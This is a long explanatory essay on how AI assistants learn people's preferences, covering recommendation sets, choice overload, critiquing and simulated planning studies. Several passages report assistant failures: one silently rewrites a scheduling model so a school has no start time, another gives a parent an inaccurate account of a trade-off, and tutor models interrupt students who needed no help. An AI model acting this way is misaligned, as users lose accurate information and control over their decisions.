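An assistant that starts with its favourite and then adds the option that most improves the pair avoids the worst of this, but it can still miss the best pair. With Maya's flats, it would start with C and add A, for a value of 8.8. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that a pair chosen this way is always at least 75% as valuable as the best pair, if people choose reliably.

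### Why the best advice is also the best question

The proof relies on a way of improving any set. For example, the assistant might ask Maya to pick between flats A and C, then recommend A if she picks A and B if she picks C. These two recommendations form a new pair, A and B. Letting Maya choose from the new pair is at least as good as asking her about the old one and then recommending a flat, because she can choose between the recommendations herself.

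Using a set as a question is also at least as valuable as using it as a recommendation, because the assistant can always recommend whichever option she picks. So if another set made a better question than the best recommendation set, the same procedure would turn it into a recommendation set better than the best one, which is impossible.

The result means that an assistant doesn't need to interview Maya before recommending flats. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) points out that she can decide when to stop, because every set she sees is already a good recommendation. The assistant also gains nothing by inventing flats for her to compare, since some set of real ones is at least as informative. The result also saves computing time. With 506 options, searching directly for the best question took two weeks, while two approximate methods of finding a good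 set to recommend each took less than a second.

### When people pick the wrong option

The analysis so far assumes that Maya always picks the flat that suits her best. Viappiani and Boutilier also consider two kinds of error.

In the first, she picks each of the less suitable options with the same small probability, however bad the option is. The best set to recommend is then still the best set to ask her to choose from, but a longer list can be worse than a shorter one. If that probability is 0.1, showing A and B is worth 8.9. Adding C would do no harm if Maya always chose perfectly, but here it lowers the value to 8.6, because C is never her favourite in this example and gives her another option to pick by mistake.

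In the second, she is more likely to confuse options that are close in value. The probability that she picks *x* is

P(x | S, θ) = exp(γU(θ, x)) / Σ exp(γU(θ, y))

where the sum runs over every option *y* in the set and a higher γ means more reliable choices. If two flats differ in utility by 1/γ, she picks the worse one about 27% of the time, and if they differ by 5/γ, less than 1% of the time. Here the best set to recommend may not be quite the best question, but for a pair the shortfall is at most 0.28/γ. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples with very unreliable choices, the best pair to recommend was worth 0.555 and the best question 0.570.

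This bound is small because people rarely make large mistakes and lose little from the small ones they make more often. For example, they seldom mistake an excellent flat for a dreadful one, but they often confuse two that are nearly as good as each other. On average, they lose most when the difference between the two options is moderate.

Neither kind of error covers every way a real choice can go wrong. Maya always has to pick something in these models, so if both flats are wrong for her, the assistant will treat her choice of the less bad one as evidence of what she likes. Like the rule for asking questions, the models also look only one step ahead and depend on the assistant's probabilities.

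### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

To state a trade-off, the assistant needs the facts about each flat as well as a guess at its utility. Suppose the listings look like this:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute each way |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1,090 | 5 minutes |
| C | £980 | 20 minutes |
| B | £850 | 45 minutes |
| D | £1,000 | 30 minutes |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Flat C dominates D because it is cheaper and closer. A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Among these three, Maya can lower her rent only by accepting a longer commute.

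Comparing one flat with the next puts the trade-off in terms Maya can picture. Moving from A to C saves £110 a month and adds 15 minutes each way. Moving from C to B saves another £130 and adds another 25 minutes each way. If she works 20 shifts a month, the first move adds 10 hours of travel and saves £11 for each extra hour. The second adds nearly 17 hours and saves about £7.80 for each. If Maya picks C, and cares only about rent and travel time, she values an hour of travelling time at between about £7.80 and £11, which few people could tell you if asked.

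Asking Maya to choose between C and D would reveal nothing, since she should pick C whatever weight she gives to rent and commute. But an assistant can safely discard a dominated option like D only if it has counted everything that matters to her. If D is the only one of the four on a quiet street and Maya sleeps during the day, C no longer dominates it.

### Critiquing

Maya can also react to a flat without choosing it. McGinty and Reilly (2011), in *On the Evolution of Critiquing Recommenders*, use the example of a shopper who asks for something like item A, but cheaper. Researchers call this a critique. Chen and Pu, in *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems*, compare a program that works this way to a salesperson, because it shows sample items and uses the customer's reactions to find something closer to what the customer wants.

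A critique can be more informative than a pick. Choosing B over A shows only that Maya prefers B overall, while "like A, but cheaper" identifies what is wrong with A and implies that the rest is fine. A critique can also raise something the assistant hadn't considered, such as "like A, but not on the ground floor". Critiques are therefore useful when none of the options fits. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) treats them as one of the ordinary things people say to a conversational recommender, along with answers to its questions.

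Sometimes Maya will ask for a flat that is cheaper than A and just as close to work. A is on the frontier, so no flat on the list is both. The assistant can then reply that the nearest cheaper flat saves £110 a month but adds 15 minutes each way. CritiqueShop, a shopping tool that Viappiani and Boutilier describe, also showed alternatives as trade-offs. Under the current recommendation it listed other products, with their better features in green and their worse ones in red. When the shopper clicked "I like this" next to one of them, that product became the new recommendation and the program updated its estimate of what the shopper wanted.

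The weakness of critiquing is that the result can depend on the first example. If Maya starts from A and asks for something a little cheaper, she may settle on C without seeing B, which would have suited her better if low rent matters most to her.

### The case against long lists

If people chose perfectly and reading took no effort, adding options could never make a set worse. In practice, every extra option takes time to read and compare. Psychologists have also argued that a long list can make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose, an effect known as choice overload.

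The best-known evidence is a study that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a grocery store tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but just 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, a larger assortment had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations). An attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket also found no overload. But the results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others. People who already knew what they liked, or knew the products well, tended to benefit from having more options.

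Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they mainly want to spend little effort. Once the analysis took these four conditions into account, larger assortments had a significant negative effect overall. The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile than their headline results suggest, since both found that the effect depends on how well people know what they want. A long list is likely to overwhelm Maya, who is new to the city and has only a vague idea of what she wants.

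The amount of detail seems to matter as well as the number of options. In one experiment in Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection, people choosing from 30 pencils were less satisfied than people choosing from 6 when the pencils differed in six attributes, but not when they differed in only one. The same pattern appeared with MP3 players. If an assistant writes a full paragraph about each flat, it may therefore take fewer flats to overload Maya.

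This evidence doesn't settle whether an assistant should show two options or five, because the small assortments in Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis averaged seven options and the large ones 34. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) offers a hint about shorter lists. People in its pilot said that six recommendations, each with an explanation, felt overwhelming, so the researchers reduced the number.

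People may also accept longer lists from a chatbot. In the experiments in *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), participants responded well to as many as 60 recommendations from ChatGPT, apparently because a long list made its information seem more accurate. But the experiments measured satisfaction and intention to buy, which don't show whether people found the best of the 60. Having a language model choose from a long list doesn't fully solve this problem. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models also choose less accurately as the number of options grows, and that they favour options near the start. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers split the list into smaller groups or had the model compare the options in different orders.

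### Order, framing and preferences that form along the way

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default, so that people can finish quickly without reading the rest. This saves effort but makes the person's choice less informative. Suppose the assistant lists A first, and 30% of the time Maya takes the first flat without really comparing. The value of showing A and B falls from 9.6 to about 8.8. If she picks A, the probability that she wants a short commute rises from 0.6 to only 0.83, whereas it would rise to 1 if she always compared the two.

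Researchers who study the preferences of language models can correct for the effect of the order in which options are presented. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented each pair of options to the model in both orders and combined the answers. An assistant can't do this with Maya because she would remember being asked the first time.

The other options in a set can also influence a choice. But the formula for the second kind of error implies that adding a flat never changes how likely Maya is to pick A relative to B. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that this assumption is controversial. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) drops it and tests algorithms that choose which items to add to a pair to promote the less popular of the two. An assistant could use the same method to steer Maya towards A, even if every flat it listed was real and accurately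 described.

Options, like questions, can also shape the preferences they are meant to reveal, because behavioural economists have found that people often construct preferences while deciding. If seeing only A and B leads Maya to care mostly about commute and rent, her pick will look like strong evidence for the assistant's original guess. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people construct some of their preferences and think recommenders have an important role in helping them do so, but argue that an assistant still needs a way to find out what those preferences are. They are right, but their proof measures every set of options against a fixed utility, so it can't show which set would help Maya form preferences she will still hold in a year. Simulated users seldom help with this. Those in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), for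 example, keep the same persona throughout a conversation, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### How many options, and which

An extra option, like a question, has to improve the decision by more than the effort of considering it. Suppose every split of Maya's priorities between commute and rent is equally likely. C alone is then worth 7.0, A and B together 7.75, and all three about 7.9. Showing two flats instead of one adds 0.75, and showing the third adds only 0.15. If considering each extra flat takes effort worth 0.2, the assistant should show A and B. If it takes effort worth 1, because she is reading on her phone between shifts, the assistant should just propose C.

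A comparison also has to work better than asking or proposing. When Maya cares about either commute or rent, proposing A and waiting for a correction is worth 9.2, as long as she notices every mismatch. Showing A and B is better only if the effort of weighing up the second flat reduces the comparison's value by less than 0.4. If she would overlook a quarter of the mismatches in a single proposal, that limit rises to 1.0. However, someone who overlooks a problem in one flat might also overlook it when choosing between two.

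The options should differ in the respects the assistant is unsure about. If it doesn't know how much someone choosing a flat cares about commute and noise, or whether she needs a spare room, her choice between two flats can't settle all three questions. The assistant can then use that choice to pick a second pair, rather than giving her eight flats to read about at once.

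## Simulated conversations: scheduling schools and other planning tasks

The formulas for questions and sets of options cover only the next step, but most real decisions take several turns. Researchers use simulated decision-makers to study whole conversations. Drossman and colleagues ran 3,488 simulated conversations about when San Francisco schools should start the day.

### Ten schools and three start times

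The problem is a small version of one the city's school district has faced. Ten schools, whose 5,857 students rely on district transport, currently start at six different times between 8:00 and 9:30. Each has to move to 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules, more than a parent could easily search without a computer.

Each simulated decision-maker has a utility function with three parts:

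U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s)

The weights add up to 1. f₁ depends on when the person's own school starts. It is 1 for their preferred end of the morning, 0.5 for 8:40 and 0 for the other end. f₂ is 1 if the peak load (the largest number of students who start at the same time) stays within the person's limit, and 0 otherwise. Peak load stands in for transport costs because a bigger rush needs more buses. f₃ works the same way for the average change from the schools' current start times, which measures disruption.

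The team started from schedules on the Pareto frontier and searched for weights and limits that made each one someone's single best outcome, because random weights would have produced many people with different weights who wanted the same schedule. The search gave 109 utility functions, and combining each with two ways of speaking and two kinds of feedback gave 436 simulated people. They also received roles such as parent, principal or transport coordinator.

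Vague speakers avoid numbers and might say the morning rush still feels a bit high, while precise speakers might ask for a peak load below 2,100. Both kinds have their utilities in their instructions and must not reveal them. They can also run any complete schedule through a calculator, which stands in for people's ability to tell whether they like a concrete plan. For half of the speakers, the calculator reports only whether the schedule is the best they can get. For the rest, it also gives the score and lists which requirements the schedule meets.

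The assistant opens with a ready-made schedule, and the simulated person reacts. The conversation ends when the calculator confirms the best possible result, when the person decides to stop, or after 20 turns. The team then scores the best schedule that came up, even if a worse one came later.

### One exchange or a whole conversation

The strongest of the team's assistants, running on GPT-4.1, produced these results:

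| | Average score | Found the best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Opening schedule, unchanged | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| The same, with instructions to share everything at once | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

The success rates are more informative than the average scores, because the opening schedule already scores 0.56 without any help.

Sharing more at the start can make a large difference. In one example, a transport coordinator asked for an earlier start at the John Muir pre-school and mentioned the effect on everyone else without giving details. The assistant's single reply scored 0.80. When the coordinator knew there would be only one reply, they added that the peak load should stay under 2,050 students, and the assistant found the best schedule. But even with instructions to share everything, nearly three quarters of the simulated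 people didn't get their best schedule in one exchange.

The simulated people had complete preferences from the start, although Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover their preferences through conversation. The simulated people could still discover which combinations were possible. They also saw more schedules in a conversation than in a single exchange, and had a calculator to identify the best one. It would have been useful to compare the conversations with an assistant that sent six varied schedules in one reply. If that assistant had done nearly as well, much of the benefit would have come from seeing more options rather than from the conversation itself.

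The success rate also depended heavily on what the simulated people could say about a schedule they didn't like:

| | Calculator reports only whether the schedule is best | Calculator also reports what is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vague speakers | 44.0% success, 8.5 turns | 69.7% success, 6.2 turns |
| Precise speakers | 70.6% success, 6.1 turns | 76.1% success, 5.3 turns |

Vague speakers who knew which requirement had failed did about as well as precise speakers who had to work it out. An assistant might therefore help vague speakers a lot by asking what bothers them about a proposal, for example whether it is the rush at 7:50 or the upheaval at other schools, though the study didn't test this.

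### Four assistants

The team compared four designs, each with more structure than the last:

| Assistant | Average score | Found the best schedule | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own code, with no background on the problem | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Writes code, with background and a base model | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same, with the solver's output as a readable timetable | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
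| Changes the model only through four fixed tools | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The assistant without background resembles an ordinary chatbot. It often tried schedules one by one instead of using a solver, a program that searches for the best schedule. Its conversations were longer partly because the set-up required the simulated people to explain the whole problem to it first. The assistant in the next design sometimes misread the solver's raw output and presented a schedule the solver hadn't produced, a problem that the readable timetable fixed.

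The code-writing assistants could also break the scheduling model. One assistant offered to show the simulated principal of Everett Middle School what would happen if some schools had no start time. When the principal agreed, the assistant rewrote the model so that the Frank McCoppin pre-school no longer needed a start time. Someone who can't read the code is unlikely to notice such a change, even if the assistant asks friendly, well-timed questions.

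The fixed tools prevent this error because none of them can leave a school without a start time. They can fix or forbid a start time, change the weight given to load and disruption, cap either of them, or remove an earlier restriction. When the same principal wanted Everett to start at 9:30 with less disruption elsewhere, the tool-using assistant reported that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes. It then offered to relax that limit, try Everett at 8:40, or protect particular schools.

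A better language model narrowed the gap. With GPT-5, the assistant without background found the best schedule in 44.7% of conversations, up from 31.4% with GPT-4.1. The tool-using assistant fell from 65.1% to 63.3%, although it called the solver about twice as often. The team wrote that assistant's instructions and tools for GPT-4.1 and suggests that retuning them could help. Newer models may narrow the gap further, at least on a problem with only 59,049 possible answers.

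### The parent at Ortega

One conversation, which the paper prints in full, shows how a person's first request can lead away from what suits them best. The simulated parent has a child at the Jose Ortega pre-school, speaks vaguely and wants an early start. These are the parent's utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Ortega starts at 7:50 | 0.252 |
| Ortega starts at 8:40 | 0.126 |
| Ortega starts at 9:30 | 0 |
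| Average change within 11.5 minutes | 0.416 |
| Peak load within 2,500 students | 0.332 |

No schedule achieves everything. The best one leaves Ortega at 9:30 and meets both district-wide limits, for a total of 0.416 + 0.332 = 0.748. The parent therefore has to give up the early start that they ask for in their first message. It took eight messages to get there:

| Schedule | Ortega | Average change | Peak load | Utility | Score |
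|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 9:30 | 8.5 min | 2,565 | 0.416 | 0.56 |
| After the parent's 2nd message | 7:50 | 19.5 min | 2,453 | 0.584 | 0.78 |
| After the 4th | 8:40 | 11.5 min | 2,565 | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| After the 6th | 8:40 | 14.5 min | 2,560 | 0.126 | 0.17 |
| After the 7th | 9:30 | 11.5 min | 2,453 | 0.748 | 1.00 |

The assistant first asked whether the parent wanted 7:50 or would accept 8:40. The parent truthfully answered 7:50, but the question was about what mattered least to them. Asking which of the three concerns mattered most would have been better, but still not enough. An honest parent would have said disruption, and the opening schedule already has the smallest possible average change. To improve on that schedule, the assistant also needed to know how much disruption and how large a rush were acceptable, and a vague speaker wouldn't give those numbers.

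The assistant's proposals indirectly revealed what the parent would accept. The parent objected to an average change of 19.5 minutes but was happier with 11.5, and objected to a peak of 2,565 students after not complaining about 2,453. By the fifth message, the assistant could have guessed that 11.5 minutes and 2,453 students would both be acceptable, though it couldn't have been sure, because people often complain about one thing at a time. Those exact figures were possible only with Ortega at 9:30, and the assistant had no sign yet that the parent would accept that.

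The assistant could have asked for that sign directly by stating a trade-off: an earlier start for Ortega meant either more upheaval for other schools or a bigger rush, while 9:30 avoided both. Showing the 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 schedules side by side would have served the same purpose, since they are worth 0.584, 0.542 and 0.748 to this parent. Instead, the parent had to volunteer in the seventh message that Ortega needn't start so early, and the next schedule was the best one.

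The fixed tools kept the model valid, but they didn't stop the assistant from misdescribing a trade-off. After the sixth message it offered two options, one allowing an average change of up to 16 minutes and the other up to 20, but the two schedules were identical. It told the parent that allowing larger changes didn't reduce the peak any further. In fact, with Ortega still at 8:40, moving Galileo High to 8:40 and Balboa High and James Lick Middle School to 7:50 cuts the peak to 2,406 students, with an average change of 17.5 minutes. The assistant had probably set a limit on the peak just below the previous one, as its instructions recommend, and the solver met it by moving a training centre with five students. The parent accepted the explanation, and the paper's commentary on the conversation doesn't mention the error.

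### The missing test of style

None of the comparisons between Drossman and colleagues' four assistants isolates the effect of interaction style. Even the step that adds background changes several things at once, including the programming language and the instructions to the simulated people.

Under its printed instructions, the strongest assistant starts from a finished schedule, asks for clarification if a request is unclear, adjusts the model, and returns one new schedule with its peak load and average change. The instructions also tell it to explain when two wishes conflict, but not to ask about priorities first, routinely show several schedules, or question whether an early start is worth pursuing. The 65.1% success rate therefore shows how well proposing and correcting can work with good tools, but not whether another approach would work better.

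The paper points out that its separate dialogue instructions make such a test possible, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one. The whole study cost $800 for eight combinations of assistant and language model, or about $100 each. So for a few hundred dollars, someone could keep the tools fixed and compare an assistant that asks about priorities first with one that proposes a schedule and one that shows three contrasting schedules.

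### Asking as often as people do

Earlier work gives reason to expect that simply asking more questions wouldn't help much. In a 2023 study, Lin and colleagues built three tasks in which two or more parties hold different information. In the first, two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers, and each sees only about 40% of the scores for how well reviewers and papers fit. In the second, an assistant who can search a database works with a traveller who has about ten preferences to plan three stops in a city. In the third, an assistant finds flights for two people who want to arrive at about the same time but can't talk to each other.

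The team first recorded 409 conversations between people. Scored against the best possible decision, people's choices averaged about 90% on the first two tasks and close to 100% on the flights. Planning a city visit took nine messages on average, including three proposals, so the human assistants made suggestions before the end of the conversation.

Then 13 people worked with GPT-3 as the assistant, in 77 conversations. These conversations were longer than the ones between people and led to worse decisions. The researchers sorted the messages by type, such as sharing information, asking and explaining, and found no major difference between the two groups. But GPT-3's questions were less useful. It tended to ask whether the person had any other preferences, while human assistants asked questions that narrowed the search. GPT-3's proposals also built on each other only superficially, for instance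 by adding one stop at a time without improving the plan.

GPT-3 was also bad at using the information it had. The researchers gave it human conversations that were complete except for the final proposal, and had it write the proposal. People had already asked all the questions, but its city plans still scored well below the human ones. An assistant can therefore fail because it doesn't know what the person wants or because it can't find the solution that fits, and better questions fix only the first problem.

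GPT-3 is out of date, and newer models search much better by themselves. In the school study, the success rate of the assistant without background rose from 11.0% with GPT-3.5 to 44.7% with GPT-5. Lin and colleagues had expected tools for the optimisation step to help as well, and later systems use a solver for that step.

### Scheduling a meeting

Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, built one of these systems, a meeting scheduler called MeetMate. They first asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they arranged. For each of 114 meetings, the employees wrote a request as if to a chatbot, entered the details into an ordinary calendar tool, and reacted to the times it suggested.

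Of the initial requests, 57% left out the meeting's length and 28% left out the period in which it should take place. Many of the later reactions concerned things that weren't on any calendar, such as a colleague's real working hours or having to pick up a child. The researchers therefore had MeetMate collect the attendees, length and period in a form before it suggests anything. It learns everything else by suggesting a time and letting the person object.

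When someone objects, MeetMate uses a language model to turn the objection into a small piece of code that checks whether a given time is acceptable. The model also ranks the new requirement against the old ones, placing it near the top if the person says "I need" and lower if they say "if possible". MeetMate then searches for the time that best satisfies the ranked list. It asks questions mainly when it can't act on a request. For example, if someone wants to meet "before I leave for vacation", it doesn't have the date, so it can ask for it.

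To do this, it has to recognise when it lacks information. In tests based on the diaries, GPT-4 judged correctly about 80% of the time whether the system had enough data to handle a requirement. When it wrote code to check a requirement, about 96% of the time slots the code accepted met that requirement. On these figures, deciding whether to ask was harder than carrying out the request.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) tests whether an assistant asks about this kind of gap, such as a missing goal, limit or business rule, before building a mathematical model. These questions have factual answers that someone in the organisation may already know, whereas the parent at Ortega had to weigh one wish against another.

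Ten people also tried MeetMate for an hour each, scheduling meetings at an invented company. Lawless and colleagues report that participants worked out what they wanted as they evaluated suggestions, and that contrasting suggestions made choosing more efficient and gave them a sense of agency. MeetMate picks contrasting times from those that score best or nearly best, since the top three might otherwise be 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00 on the same morning. But the study is weak evidence that three suggestions work better than one, because only three people completed the matching task with one suggestion, and the task with three was always scheduled last.

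### One solution at a time

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) presents a similar system from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. A user might ask for faster deliveries, or for a compromise between two earlier solutions. A language model converts the request into weights, priorities or targets, a solver finds one solution, and the system explains how it interpreted the request. The system is instructed to make a reasonable assumption when a request is ambiguous, so it proposes a solution where another assistant might ask for clarification.

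Ceyhan tested the system with simulated users that had less information about their own preferences than those in the school study. They received the score of each solution presented, but not their utility function. This is closer to the position of someone who can't describe what they want but recognises it when they see it, although real people don't get an exact score.

The simulated users also worked with two older methods that return several solutions at once. In the reference-point method, the user gives a target for each goal. In NIMBUS, the user marks which goals should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. The problems were abstract, such as choosing items that fit within a weight limit and contribute to several goals. These are the averages for 30 runs with three goals and a linear utility function. The shortfall is 0% for the best solution on the Pareto frontier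 and 100% for the worst.

| | Requests | Solutions inspected | Runs that found the best | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-point method | 6.5 | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| NIMBUS | 7.3 | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4% |
| ParetoChat | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2% |
| ParetoChat, with instructions to continue longer | 13.4 | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7% |

With more time, ParetoChat did about as well as the reference-point method. Its users inspected 40% fewer solutions but made twice as many requests, so which method takes less effort depends on whether it is harder to read a solution or make a request. The school study counted only turns, which would favour the methods that show several solutions at once.

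ParetoChat did less well with four goals, where even its longer version found the best solution in 7 runs, compared with 14 for the reference-point method. It also had the largest average shortfall on all four types of problem when the utility function was nonlinear. The comparison is not purely between one solution and several, because the users also expressed their wishes in different ways.

In a trial on past delivery data, the system assumed what the user wanted instead of asking, and got it wrong. The user wanted the smallest possible delivery delay and twice asked what the minimum was. The system kept giving delay a large weight instead of absolute priority, and the total delay was 288 minutes, then 288, then 285. It used absolute priority only after the user named the mathematical method for it, and the result was no better on delay and worse on another goal. The system could have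 cleared up the misunderstanding by asking, "Do you want the shortest delay whatever it does to the rest?" It showed its weights after each attempt, but a user has to understand them to spot the mistake.

### What simulated people leave out

Neither the school study nor Ceyhan compared the simulated people with real ones on the same task. Other tests of simulated users, such as the customer-service and tutoring studies by Seshadri and colleagues and in *SimulatorArena*, have given mixed results.

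The simulation's most obvious omission is fatigue. Ceyhan cites a 1997 finding by Korhonen and Wallenius that people using interactive methods often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired. The simulated parent at Ortega read five complete timetables and never lost patience. A real parent who gave up after the sixth message would have seen nothing better than the 7:50 schedule, which scores 0.78. If they had accepted the last schedule shown, they would have ended up with one that scores 0.17. The study would still have recorded 0.78, because it counts the best schedule seen.

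The simulated people in the school study sometimes gave up. Under the printed instructions, they weren't allowed to stop before reaching the maximum, but about a third of the conversations with the strongest assistant ended short of it. According to the appendix, this was more likely when the assistant struggled to make progress. This looks a little like human frustration, but the researchers didn't set how readily the simulated people gave up or check it against how soon real parents stop.

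Inattention matters just as much, because a proposal works only if the person notices what is wrong with it. The simulated people checked every new timetable with a calculator, so they never missed a row or misjudged a limit. Real parents would probably look for their own child's school first, and might not notice that another school had moved by 40 minutes. The results therefore probably overstate how well an assistant does when it proposes and waits for corrections.

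Real people may also do better than the simulated users did. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 did worse when another copy of GPT-3 played the user than when a person did. The researchers suggest that people partly made up for its failures by volunteering information and keeping the conversation on track. A real parent might have asked the assistant at the start why Ortega was at 9:30, and learned about the trade-off seven messages sooner.

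These omissions affect some results more than others. A timetable that leaves a school without a start time is wrong no matter who reads it, so the advantage of fixed tools over free-form code probably holds for real users. The gap between one exchange and a full conversation depends much more on the user's patience and careful checking, so it could be much smaller for real people.

Changing one's mind is harder to simulate, because scoring requires preferences that stay fixed. The parent at Ortega seems to grow more willing to accept a later start, but their utilities never changed during the conversation. Korhonen and Wallenius also found that people's final choice can depend on where they start and which options they see along the way. With fixed utilities, a simulation can show that a bad starting point slows someone down, but not that it changes what they want. Even the real people in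 Lin and colleagues' study were assigned their preferences, so they had no reason to change their minds.

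## Tests and training: how often assistants ask

The assistants in the school study had detailed instructions on how to run a conversation. Someone looking for a flat usually gives an assistant no such instructions, so they get its default behaviour. In most recent tests, language models seldom ask questions, although the rate varies widely with the model and the task. Training probably explains part of this behaviour, which several teams have tried to change.

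To ask well, an assistant has to notice that information is missing, choose a question whose answer would help, and use the answer. It can be good at one of these and bad at another, and most tests measure only one or two.

### Noticing a gap without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions that people had originally typed into Google. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Each model answered the questions and, in a separate run, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model then checked the answers for clarifying questions. These are the results for six of the ten:

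| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but don't act on it. The results for clear questions suggest that the models detect it less well than this implies. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two. If these models had asked a question whenever they judged a request ambiguous, they would have been exhausting to use. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two better, but their answers showed almost none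 of that ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked about clear questions (5.4%) slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

The models asked even fewer questions when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages. Their average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about them fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages can help a model find the cast of each film, but they don't show which film the user meant. An assistant given a page of rental listings might make the same mistake and answer without asking because it has plenty of facts about the flats.

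The test probably understates how often models ask in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to answer the question. A wrong guess about a film also does the user little harm. All ten models are now out of date.

Newer models also have trouble deciding when to ask. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two Qwen3 models. They argue that whether a model faces an ambiguity depends on what it knows. For example, the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, but a model that has learned about only one of the films knows only one answer. They propose that a model should ask if it knows several valid answers, answer if it knows one, and decline if it knows none.

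Putting this rule in the prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when necessary. A longer procedure usually worked better. The model lists possible answers, rewrites the question to point to just one of them, and answers the rewritten question several times. An answer counts only if the model keeps giving it. So the model seems to do better when it works out the alternatives before deciding whether to ask.

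But under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film will confidently name Scarlett Johansson to someone who meant the 1967 one, when asking "Which film?" would have exposed the problem. The rule also suits facts better than preferences, because no matter how much an assistant knows about flats, it still has to learn from Maya whether she works nights.

### Stepping in earlier than people do

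Models that seldom ask questions can still be quick to offer help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play a student who reasons aloud through 1,500 problems in maths, code debugging and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher and read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or interrupt with a message, but it could interrupt only once per problem.

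The four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average they interrupted on 90% of the problems, after reading 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

Fifty people then took the teacher's role on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them decided as they read, like the models, and the other half read all the reasoning first. This is how those who decided as they read compare with the models on the same puzzles:

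| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted the student | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning read before interrupting | 74% | 24% |
| Interrupted a student who would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |

Some people sent the student a message saying only that an idea wouldn't work, or that the reasoning so far was sound, but no model did.

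But when the models could read everything before deciding, including whether the final answer was right, they interrupted on 54% of all the problems and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So they can leave a student alone when they have evidence that help isn't needed, but they rarely wait for the evidence. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

The early interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. They didn't help the student solve a related problem afterwards. But the student was a language model with the earlier exchange in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how people learn.

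Tutoring also differs from helping with a decision, because a puzzle has a right answer that the teacher may already know. The comparison fits most closely when a person is still working out what they want. If Maya starts thinking aloud about whether to live near the hospital, an assistant that behaved like these teachers would recommend a flat before she had finished. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody has published the same comparison for their successors.

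### How long an answer stays useful

An assistant that carries out a long task can also ask too late. Suppose Maya's assistant has already arranged eight viewings near the hospital when it learns that she would rather live by the river. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses this as an upper limit on what an answer is worth after the agent has started work:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))

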